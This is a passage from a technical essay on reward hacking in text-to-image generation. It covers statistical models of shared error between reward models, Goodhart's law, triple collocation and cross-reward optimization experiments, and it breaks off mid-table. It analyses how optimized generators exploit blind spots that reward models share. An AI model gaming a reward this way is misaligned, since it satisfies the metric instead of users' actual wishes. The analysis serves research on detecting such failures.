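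$$\Delta R_2 = k\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,Q + \mathrm{Var}\,S}{\mathrm{SD}(R_1)}, \qquad \Delta Q = k\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,Q}{\mathrm{SD}(R_1)}, \qquad \frac{\Delta Q}{\Delta R_2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,Q}{\mathrm{Var}\,Q + \mathrm{Var}\,S}$$

The last ratio is the real share of the held-out gain. Neither k nor the private errors appear in it.

In best-of-16 selection with all four variances equal to 1, R₁ has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the target reward gains 1.77 × 1.73 ≈ 3.06. The held-out reward gains 2.04 and quality gains 1.02. The target's gain consists of equal parts of quality, shared error and private error, and switching to the held-out reward removes only the private error. Two-thirds of the gain therefore carries over to the held-out reward, but half of what carries over is shared error. If the target reward had measured quality perfectly, selection among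 the same 16 images would have raised quality by 1.77.

Generating more images per prompt does not change the share of the gain that is real. With N = 64, all three gains grow by about a third, so the held-out reward still overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

The result also holds for exponential tilting, which Aouad and colleagues study as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tilting multiplies the original probability of each output by an exponential function of its reward. If the variables are jointly normal, this shifts the mean of X in proportion to Cov(X, R₁), just as best-of-N selection does. The formula for the gain is the same, except that √(2K) replaces k, where K is the KL divergence from the original generator.

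### Why two reward models cannot reveal a shared error

Now suppose that quality has variance 2 and there is no shared error. Each reward still has variance 3 and their covariance is still 2, so their correlation is still 0.67 and selection raises each by the same amount as before. But quality now gains 2.04, the same as the held-out reward.

Quality can even fall while both scores rise in the same way. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error is independent of the goal. If Q and S have covariance c, their formula makes the real share of the held-out gain

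$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,Q + c}{\mathrm{Var}\,Q + \mathrm{Var}\,S + 2c}$$

The assumption that quality varies more than the shared error keeps this share positive. If the shared error varies more than quality and tends to be larger for worse images, the share can be negative. The table gives the gains under best-of-16 selection for all three cases, with private errors of variance 1.

| Case | Var Q | Var S | Cov(Q, S) | Gain in R₁ | Gain in R₂ | Gain in Q |
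|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| No shared error | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Shared error favours bad images | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | 3.06 | 2.04 | −0.51 |

Collecting more scores would not show how much of the covariance comes from quality. The means, variances and covariance of two jointly normal rewards fully determine their joint distribution, and these are the same in all three rows. Scoring a million images instead of a thousand would only measure the covariance of 2 more precisely.

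Earth scientists have the same problem when two satellites measure the same quantity. *Global soil moisture data fusion by Triple Collocation Analysis* writes the covariance of two moisture estimates as a term for the true signal plus terms for errors, including the covariance between the two products' errors. Researchers can compute only the total from the two sets of estimates.

### What a third measure adds

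The usual remedy in that field, triple collocation, is to add a third measure with separate errors. For images, this could be a set of human ratings H = Q + E₃, with E₃ independent of the rest. The covariance of H with either reward contains no shared error, so when Q and S are independent,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,H) = \mathrm{Var}\,Q, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(R_1,H) = \mathrm{Var}\,S$$

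Cov(R₁, H) is 1 in the table's shared-error case and 2 in the case without shared error. It is −0.5 when the shared error favours bad images, and the negative sign alone shows that selecting on R₁ makes images worse. A team can also rate the selected images and a random sample of the unselected ones, and the expected difference in ratings is the gain in Q.

These calculations depend on equal loading, which now has to hold for the human ratings too. Suppose there is no shared error, but the raters use a compressed scale on which one unit of quality adds only half a point. Cov(R₁, H) is then 1 instead of 2, and the formula incorrectly gives a shared error variance of 1. The estimated change in quality would still have the right direction, but its size relative to the held-out gain would be wrong.

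A second, independent panel of raters solves the problem of scale. With ratings Hₐ and H_b from the two panels, the part of the rewards' covariance that comes from quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,H_a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_2,H_b)}{\mathrm{Cov}(H_a,H_b)}$$

Each panel's loading appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the rewards' loadings. For the raters with the compressed scale, this gives 1 × 1/0.5 = 2, the correct value. The method works only if the panels share no errors with each other or with the reward models. If raters working quickly also prefer saturated images, their ratings contain some of S, and the calculation counts it as quality.

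Correlations offer a rougher check for shared error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* shows that two methods with independent errors should correlate with each other at about the product of their correlations with the truth. In the shared-error case above, each reward correlates with quality at 0.58, so independent errors would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between the rewards, but the actual correlation is 0.67. Noise in human ratings lowers their correlation with the rewards, so unless one corrects for it, this test can indicate shared error where there is none.

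The third measure has to be free of S, but it doesn't have to be human. Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, compared two wind products derived from satellite images with readings from weather balloons. They caution that ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, is not independent, because it uses balloon readings and satellite winds. HPSv3 would be a poor third measure for PickScore and HPS v2 for much the same reason, since its developers trained it partly on both models' preference data.

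Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) took this precaution with language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They evaluated tuned models with a larger reward model, but noted that it had been trained on the same preference data as the target reward models, so its errors might be correlated with theirs. They therefore added a judge that had not been trained on that data.

Even with a suitable third measure, triple collocation relies on strong assumptions. *A harmonized global gridded transpiration product based on collocation analysis* lists four: each measure is linearly related to the truth, the statistics of the signal and errors stay constant, the errors are unrelated to the truth, and the errors are unrelated to one another. It adds that real data often violate some of them. The second assumption is a particular concern in image generation because tuning a generator changes the images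 that the reward models score.

### Two linear scores on one encoder

The model so far treats S as given. To see where it could come from, consider two reward models that share a frozen encoder f and differ only in their final weights:

$$s_1(x) = w_1 \cdot f(x), \qquad s_2(x) = w_2 \cdot f(x)$$

Two aesthetic predictors trained on different ratings would have this form. For a fixed prompt, so would two CLIP-style rewards with the same image encoder but different text encoders, because each reward's text vector for that prompt acts as its weights.

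Suppose that optimization moves the image's features a distance t in the direction of w₁. The target score rises by t‖w₁‖, and the held-out score changes by

$$\Delta s_2 = t\,\lVert w_2 \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂. With weights of equal length and an angle of 60°, the held-out score rises half as much as the target. At 90° it does not change, and beyond 90° it falls. A shared encoder therefore does not force two scores to rise together. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular, so a small angle must come from something else, such as labels that reward the same features. PickScore and HPS v2 can move in opposite directions despite starting from the same encoder, and the linear model allows for this.

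The angle between the weights is not the whole story, because some combinations of features occur together in generated images. Yu and colleagues' Gaussian model accounts for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the features. Selecting on s₁ raises s₂ by

$$\Delta s_2 = k\,\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}}$$

Suppose one reward model scores only sharpness and the other only contrast, so that their weights are perpendicular. If both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 among the generated images, best-of-16 selection for sharpness also raises contrast by 0.88 standard deviations. Another generator might produce sharp images with no extra contrast, in which case the same selection with the same reward models would not raise contrast. Gradient methods change pixels or generator weights, so they may not be able to move the features exactly along w₁.

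Whatever the angle, neither score reflects a difference that f discards, but this does not always inflate the held-out gain. Let A be the part of quality that the encoder retains and D the part it discards, such as whether a hand has five fingers. Suppose each reward equals A plus a private error, so both omit D. If D is independent of A among the candidates, selection does not change the average of D, and the held-out gain equals the gain in quality.

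The held-out reward rises more than quality does when A and D are negatively correlated. For example, images with several people might look richer but contain more malformed hands. With Var A = 2, Var D = 1 and a covariance of −1 between them, best-of-16 selection raises the held-out reward by 2.04 but quality by only 1.02, as in the shared-error row of the table. Training the generator carries a further risk, because neither reward penalizes it for making hands worse. Gao and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimizing a proxy that omits relevant features can, under certain conditions, reduce true utility without limit.

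*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports that widely used image rewards share a "universal blind spot" that lets generators keep producing structural flaws. The rewards it examines cover aesthetics, human preference and image-text match, so a single encoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Preference labels that seldom depend on such flaws could also produce the blind spot.

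### What fine-tuning changes

PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward fine-tune at least part of their encoders. Fine-tuning replaces f with two different encoders, f₁ and f₂, so a change in the image can move their features in different directions. Fine-tuning can also recover a detail missing from the original encoder's final vector, if earlier layers still contain it and the labels depend on it. HPS v2 keeps its early layers frozen, so training the later layers cannot recover detail that the frozen layers have lost.

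How far the two models diverge depends on what their preference data covers. Yu and colleagues prove that, in simple networks trained by gradient descent, the weights keep their starting values in any direction in which the training examples don't vary, because the gradient has no component in that direction.

When two linear reward models are fine-tuned from the same weights w₀, each model's weights change only in the directions its own training data covers. If optimization then moves the features by a step v that is orthogonal to all of those directions, both scores change by the same amount, w₀·v. The models agree because neither learned anything about v from its data. If w₀ rewards this step and people dislike the result, both models make the same error, even if every preference label was correct and the two datasets had nothing in common.

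Real reward models are nonlinear, and what they learn from one kind of image also affects their scores on others, so the agreement will not be perfect. Yu and colleagues' proofs cover only a linear network and a two-layer network in which training changes only the first layer. But the mechanism fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models for language models overrate each other's preferred outputs when they share a pretraining seed.

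### Goodhart's law and strong optimization

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to fail under optimization. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. The better-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

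*Embedded Agency (2019)* describes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes outside the range where the correlation held. The paper compares the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

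The model with independent normal errors contains only regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a single reward. If the proxy equals true reward X plus independent noise Z, then a fraction Var X/(Var X + Var Z) of the proxy's gain is a gain in true reward. In the worked example this fraction is only one-third, but quality still rises as long as the target reward does.

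Gao and colleagues' gold scores eventually fell, so regressional Goodhart cannot be the only mechanism. They fit the curve R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They attribute α being lower than the proxy score's slope to regressional Goodhart, and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. The normal model is consistent with this reading, because under exponential tilting it predicts that quality rises linearly with d, which is the α term alone.

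Their example of extremal Goodhart is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Colour saturation in images could work the same way. Among ordinary generated images, the more saturated one may be better, in which case rewarding saturation is not an error and S is small. Rewarding it becomes an error once the generator produces colours more extreme than any in the training pairs.

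*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task (2026)* gives a toy example in which the true reward rises and then falls under best-of-N selection. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that the original model seldom produces. With few samples these outputs rarely appear, so the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68. As N grows, they appear more often and are selected, and the true reward falls toward 0.10. With another proxy, which overrates an output that is already common, the true reward declines from the start.

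Whether best-of-N selection runs into such a decline depends on the extremes of the error distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens as N grows when quality is bounded:

| Error in the reward | True quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal | Keeps rising toward the maximum |
| Independent, Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off above the starting average |
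| Independent, heavy-tailed | Falls back to the starting average after any initial gain |
| Normal, with the largest spread for low-quality outputs | Can end below random selection |

The case in the last row can arise with ordinary error distributions. If a reward model is less reliable on bad images, its very highest scores will tend to be mistakes about bad images. If the held-out model is unreliable on the same images and errs in the same direction, it will score them highly too.

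An average over all images can easily miss this, because selection depends on so few of them. Half of all best-of-16 winners come from about the top 4% of the target's score distribution, and half of best-of-64 winners come from about the top 1%. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the reward ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time and still failed under selection.

The evidence from real language-model rewards is mixed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Gui and colleagues found few failures in public data, all of them in code generation. But when Yu and colleagues used a small reward model to select answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. Best-of-N selection is also limited to images the original generator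 can produce with reasonable probability, whereas gradient methods can make images that would almost never appear among 64 samples.

Under strong optimization, the real share of a held-out gain is therefore no longer constant, because the optimized generator produces a different distribution of images from the one described by the variances of Q and S. A held-out reward can reveal an extremal failure if it learned a different rule for extreme images than the training reward did. If it learned the same rule, or inherited it from the same encoder, both scores will keep rising as quality falls. Human ratings of ordinary images would not reveal the failure either, so the ratings used to estimate the shared error need to include images from the tuned generator, ideally at several stages of its training.

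## Agreement between reward models on fixed sets of images

The simplest way to look for shared errors is to score the same images with several reward models, without optimizing anything. Most published comparisons check each model's scores against human preferences. The table gives the percentage of image pairs in each of four test sets for which a scorer favoured the image that people preferred. HPDv3 is the dataset used to train HPSv3.

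| Scorer | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.1 | 48.6 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 62.9 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| One person against another | 78.1 | – | 68.0 | 65.3 |

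Most of the ImageReward and HPD v2 figures come from Wu and colleagues, and most of the Pick-a-Pic figures come from Kirstain and colleagues. The HPDv3 column, the HPSv3 row and HPS v2's result on Pick-a-Pic come from Ma and colleagues. They also report 61.6% for PickScore on ImageReward's test set, where Wu and colleagues report 62.9%, so a gap of a point or so between two models means little.

PickScore beats HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2 beats PickScore on HPD v2, as expected from their training data. HPSv3's training data included pairs from all four sources. On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 and ImageReward itself both score about 65%, which is also how often two people agree on that set.

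### Why the aesthetic predictor's accuracy varies so much

The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, yet it is more accurate than ImageReward on HPD v2. On Pick-a-Pic it does no better than chance. The choice of images explains part of this difference. The HPD v2 test set contains real photographs and images from nine generators of very different quality, so the better image is often obvious without the prompt. Annotators agreed with one another 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

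Wu and colleagues' instructions to annotators also favoured appearance. Annotators were told to rank a more attractive image with higher visual fidelity above one that matched the prompt better, and to rely on the prompt mainly when the images were about equally appealing. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and annotators are told to prefer a clean image in which the horns have become elf ears to a blurry one with a distorted structure. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore loses little accuracy on rankings made under these rules.

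Pick-a-Pic's pairs come from a few related generators, and the person who chose between the images had written the prompt. Its chance level is 56.8% because of how ties are scored. A scorer that called every pair a tie would get half a point for each pair with a winner and a full point for each real tie. If the chance level was calculated this way, about 14% of the pairs are ties, and a scorer with little information could do best by always declaring a tie.

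Results are similar in a comparison without ties. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several scorers on preference pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. The aesthetic predictor chose the preferred image 50.9% of the time, ImageReward 64.6% and PickScore 74.8%, although PickScore may have been trained on some of these pairs.

How well an image-only scorer agrees with human preference therefore depends heavily on the dataset. Its agreement with the other reward models probably does too, but these accuracies cannot confirm that, because two models can both predict human preference poorly and still agree with each other.

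### Agreement between two reward models

There appears to be no published matrix of pairwise correlations among ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor on a common set of images. Accuracies leave a wide range of possibilities. If two models have accuracies a and b on the same pairs, the share of pairs on which they agree lies between

$$|a+b-1| \quad\text{and}\quad 1-|a-b|$$

On HPDv3, PickScore is right on 65.6% of pairs and HPS v2 on 65.3%. With these accuracies, the two models could agree on anywhere from 31% of the pairs to nearly all of them, and both could be wrong on anywhere from none to 34%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12%. Anyone with the two models' scores for each pair could calculate the actual share in minutes, and it would be more useful for choosing a held-out reward than either model's accuracy.

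The nearest published substitute is a table of counts in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026), which trains predictors on HPS v2 scores and uses them to select SDXL outputs for 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts. The table shows how often the selected image beats the standard output under HPS v2, HPSv3, ImageReward and PickScore, separately and in combination. Under HPS v2 itself, the selected image won on 52 to 58 prompts, depending on the predictor. Because these wins are so close to half, the counts provide little evidence of how the models score pairs of images with larger differences.

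The paper also finds that improvements under HPS v2 and PickScore carry over to the other models more often than improvements under ImageReward. HPS v2 and PickScore share an encoder, which could explain this, but their higher accuracy on Pick-a-Pic could too. A more accurate model is more likely to select images that other reasonable models also score highly.

For each of 100 prompts, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images and compared the ones that PickScore, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor each scored highest. PickScore's top image had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's on 68.5% of prompts, and a higher CLIP score than the aesthetic predictor's on 90.5%. PickScore thus appears to overlap with both, and probably more with CLIP, the kind of model it was fine-tuned from. But the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt into account, so its top images were easy to beat on CLIP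 score.

### Agreement on rankings of generators

Researchers often rank generators by their average reward-model score over many prompts. Two reward models can agree much more on these rankings than on single images. Suppose their scores share a component that varies between generators, with variance 0.2, and each model has independent noise on every image, with variance 0.8. On single images from different generators, their correlation is 0.2. After averaging over 100 images per generator, the noise variance falls to 0.008 and the correlation rises to 0.96.

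Averaging removes only errors that vary from image to image. If a generator consistently produces saturated colours and both reward models overrate saturation, the error remains in both averages, however many images the researchers use.

Ma and colleagues compared several scorers' rankings of the 11 generators in a benchmark with human rankings. They report Spearman's correlation, which compares the generators' positions in the two rankings, and Kendall's, which depends on how many pairs of generators the rankings put in the same order.

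| Scorer | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| HPS v2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The aesthetic predictor nearly matches ImageReward here too, so differences in general appearance seem to explain much of the ranking of these generators. With 11 generators, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.95, so the data cannot separate the middle four scorers, though CLIP looks clearly worse. HPS v2 correlates well overall but gave identical scores to three of the stronger generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev.

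The correlations were lower for closely related generators. Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 user choices to give Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, to 45 generator settings. These were four models run with different guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt steers the image. They recalculated the ratings from each scorer's choices. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because it was trained on choices from the same app.

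Wu and colleagues plotted HPS v2 against CLIP and aesthetic scores for the generators in their benchmark. They singled out CogView2, which makes attractive images but follows prompts less well. A generator like this can rank high on the aesthetic predictor and lower on a scorer that takes the prompt as input, so scorers can disagree even when their scores are averaged for each generator.

### Errors on prompts about composition

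*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compares 12 metrics with human scores on 2,400 images. The prompts test whether a generator correctly renders details such as the colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects. The aesthetic predictor's Spearman correlation with the human scores was below 0.2 in all eight categories, which is unsurprising because it does not take the prompt as input.

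The colour category helps test the earlier concern that models built on CLIP may fail to tell which object should be which colour. CLIP had a correlation of 0.28 with the human scores. Two fine-tuned versions of CLIP, PickScore and the first version of HPS, had correlations of 0.26 and 0.22, while ImageReward reached 0.58. Preference training seems to have done little to improve colour judgements in the two fine-tuned models. It is therefore risky to use one to check the other on colour prompts, although their similar correlations do not prove that they fail on the same images.

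ImageReward's advantage probably does not come simply from using a BLIP model. A metric based on BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, reached only 0.25 on colour. Kasaei and colleagues describe this metric as comparing the prompt with a caption generated from the image, whereas ImageReward compares the prompt's words with the image itself. ImageReward's annotators also rated how well each image matched its prompt, which may have helped.

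A regression in the same study offers indirect evidence that the metrics overlap. On its own, PickScore has a weak positive correlation with human scores for three-dimensional arrangements (0.14), but its coefficient is −2.80 in a linear model that includes all 12 metrics. The sign can change like this when the other metrics already account for the part of PickScore that agrees with human scores, and the rest correlates negatively with human scores. The change could also be partly noise, since there are only 300 images per category on average.

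### Deliberately unattractive images

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how reward models score images when the prompt asks for something most people would consider ugly. They had a language model rewrite 300 COCO captions so that each requested two to four undesirable qualities, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model scored both images against the rewritten prompt, so it should usually have scored the image made from that prompt higher.

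Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, to check that the second image followed the rewritten prompt better. Its ratings agreed closely with human ratings, and the team dropped ties. In the table, AUROC measures how well a scorer's confidence separates pairs where the unattractive image was the right answer from pairs where it was not, with 0.5 being chance.

| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
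|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The study's other statistics imply that the unattractive image was the right answer in at least 90% of the pairs. Accuracy therefore mostly measures how often a scorer chose that image, and the data behind the AUROC values include few pairs in which the other image was right.

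All six preference models did worse than untuned CLIP and BLIP, so they err in the same direction. The encoders are unlikely to be the source of the error, because the untuned models could usually recognize the requested qualities. The clearest comparison is between ImageReward and BLIP-L, which is close to the model ImageReward started from. CLIP-L is less closely matched to PickScore and HPS v2.1, because PickScore, and presumably HPS v2.1, started from a larger CLIP trained on different data.

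Preference labels are a more likely cause, and they can also explain why the size of the error varies. PickScore and HPS v2.1 probably share a starting encoder, but PickScore chose the right image far more often. Pick-a-Pic users judged images for their own prompts, so someone who asked for a grim picture could prefer a grim one. HPS v2's annotators had instructions to put appearance first. If HPS v2.1 uses similar labels, its worse result is expected. HPSv3 did worst even though its encoder came from the same Qwen family as the judge. Guo and colleagues point out that its developers trained only on pairs with very high agreement among annotators, which would remove many unconventional preferences.

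In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues generated happy images and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. Given a prompt for anger, BLIP chose the angry version 96% of the time, HPS v2 70%, ImageReward 55% and HPSv3 19%. All three preference models also did worse than BLIP on fear and sadness. If a generator is optimized for ImageReward, a held-out evaluation with HPSv3 could therefore miss a drift toward cheerful faces, even though the two models have different encoders.

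Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers intended, which is to find images that people generally like. A low score for a deliberately ugly picture may be correct in an evaluation of general appeal, but it is wrong in an evaluation of whether users get what they asked for.

### Richly detailed images

Ba and colleagues report that reward models also share a tendency to underrate images that contain more detail than the prompt mentions. They used language models to add compatible detail to 800 short prompts, then made images from both versions with six generators. The scores below are averages for three of these generators, with the short prompt's result first.

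| Generator | ImageReward | HPS v2 | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| SDXL | 0.719 → 0.687 | 0.272 → 0.271 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.982 → 0.967 | 0.279 → 0.278 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

On all six generators, the detailed images scored lower on ImageReward, HPS v2, PickScore, CLIP and BLIP's matching score, and higher on the aesthetic predictor. The models thus divide by whether they read the prompt, with CLIP and BLIP models on the same side. Ba and colleagues explain this with an approximation for the CLIP score of an image v and text t:

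$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Here I(v) and I(t) are the amounts of information in the image and the text, and I(v;t) is the amount they share. If the text contains 2 units, all of them present in an image with 4 units, the score is 2/√8, or 0.71. Adding 4 units of background detail to the image lowers the score to 2/√16, or 0.5, although the image still shows everything the user asked for. This is a useful analogy, but CLIP's cosine similarity does not calculate these quantities.

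The effect is small for newer generators. PickScore's average fell by at most 0.12 on the five generators other than Stable Diffusion 1.5. A difference of 0.12 between two images corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53% to 47%.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is error. Ba and colleagues treat the more detailed image as better because of how they made it, without asking people to vote on each pair, but someone who types a short prompt may want a simple picture. In another of their tests, PickScore scored the detailed image above the user's preferred Pick-a-Pic image 75.4% of the time, and HPS v2 did so 71.6% of the time. But the detailed images in that test came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a much newer generator than those used for Pick-a-Pic, so their better overall quality may have outweighed any penalty for detail.

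### From ordinary images to optimized ones

Agreement on ordinary images does not show how two reward models will behave on images produced by optimization. One reason is that images in ordinary test sets differ widely in quality. Suppose that in the statistical model above, quality has variance 3, and the shared error and each private error have variance 1. The two rewards then have a correlation of 0.8, and shared error accounts for a quarter of their covariance. If optimization reduces the variance in quality to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.56, but shared error's share of the covariance rises to four-fifths.

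A change of images can lower a reward model's accuracy even without optimization. Many of the images in HPDv3 come from generators newer than PickScore and HPS v2. PickScore's accuracy drops from 79.8% on HPD v2 to 65.6% on HPDv3, and HPS v2's drops from 83.3% to 65.3%. Noisier labels are an unlikely cause, because Ma and colleagues report higher annotator agreement on HPDv3 (76.5%) than on HPD v2 (59.9%).

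Optimization can also reduce a reward model's ability to distinguish images. *HPSv3++* (2026), which introduces a successor to HPSv3, reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within groups of images falls from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning. Some of this decline is natural, since the generated images become more similar. But the paper also finds that HPSv3's scores are less spread out for images from Qwen-Image, a generator absent from its training data, than for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on new human comparisons of Qwen-Image outputs doubled the spread for that generator, from 2.79 to 5.63, and barely changed it for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Evidently, the original HPSv3 had been giving similar scores to images even when people clearly preferred some to others.

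Low agreement on a fixed test set would not rule out shared errors under optimization. If both reward models overrate extreme saturation but few test images are that saturated, the error will hardly affect their correlation.

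## Experiments that optimize one reward and measure the others

Light optimization of one image reward usually raises the others, but heavy optimization can lower them. Both patterns have exceptions, even for PickScore and HPS v2, which start from the same encoder.

### Selecting partial images with a reward model

The lightest form of optimization selects among a generator's outputs without changing the generator. *TTS-VAR* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) does this with Infinity, which generates an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. The method starts many partial images for each prompt. At two of the later stages, a reward model scores them, and higher-scoring ones are more likely to continue.

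The table shows the method's results with three different rewards when it finishes four images per prompt (N = 4). The GenEval benchmark checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Reward used for selection | ImageReward | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic Predictor v2.5 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 0.3042 | 0.581 | 0.695 |
| Aesthetic Predictor v2.5 | 1.12 | 0.3056 | 0.611 | 0.684 |
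| ImageReward | 1.46 | 0.3112 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| HPS v2.1 | 1.28 | 0.3154 | 0.584 | 0.726 |

Selecting by ImageReward or HPS v2.1 raised every score in the table. The two models have different encoders and, as far as anyone has documented, different training labels. The GenEval score also rose, and GenEval does not predict preferences, so much of the improvement is probably real.

Selecting by the aesthetic predictor slightly raised HPS v2.1 and slightly lowered ImageReward and GenEval. Increasing N from 2 to 4 raised the aesthetic score from 0.600 to 0.611 but lowered GenEval, which measures how well images match the prompt, from 0.697 to 0.684, as expected from a reward that ignores the prompt.

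The choice of baseline can reverse how these results are interpreted. Chen and colleagues compare the three rewards with ordinary best-of-4 selection, which apparently used ImageReward and already scored 1.35 on it. Selecting by HPS v2.1 gives an ImageReward score of 1.28, which seems like a drop from that baseline but is a rise from the 1.13 of unselected images.

The three rewards may also have influenced selection to different degrees. The chance that a partial image continues is proportional to exp(10r), where r is its reward. If two partial images differ by 0.5 on ImageReward, the better one is about 150 times as likely to continue, but if they differ by 0.01 on HPS v2.1, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Unless the team rescaled the scores, HPS v2.1 had little influence at these stages. That could explain why, at N = 2, selecting by ImageReward raised HPS v2.1 slightly more (to 0.3106)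 than selecting by HPS v2.1 did (to 0.3102). Chen and colleagues attribute ImageReward's advantage to its ability to separate good samples from bad ones.

### Training on pairs labelled by nine rewards

The most complete cross-reward experiment is on inpainting, in which a generator fills a masked region of an image according to a prompt. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) is the original study, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends it.

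The team generated 16 candidate fillings for each prompt and masked image. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a preference pair for DPO. If the scores are roughly normal, the two images in a pair differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average. The team repeated this with nine rewards: ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2, HPSv3, the aesthetic predictor, UnifiedReward, VQAScore, plain CLIP, and Perception Encoder, a newer model trained similarly to CLIP. Every run used the same learning rate, β and number of steps (2,000), so only the labels differed.

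The experiment also included a control run with randomly labelled pairs, which shows how much the scores move when the labels carry no information. GPT-4 rated each result out of 100, with up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structural coherence and 30 for the match to the prompt. GPT-4 did not label any training pairs, so its ratings are an outside check on all nine runs.

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, however. On 500 random pairs of inpainting results, it agreed with human volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPS v2, 80% for PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, and 77% for ImageReward. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points. GPT-4's scores also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 on BrushBench, the benchmark used in the next two tables, so differences of less than a point mean little.

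### BrushNet: PickScore and HPS v2 disagree

BrushNet is a diffusion model for inpainting. The first row of the table gives its scores before training, and the other rows give the change after training on each reward's labels. The ImageReward values appear to be multiplied by 10, and the PickScore and HPS v2 values by 100.

| Source of labels | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | GPT-4 |
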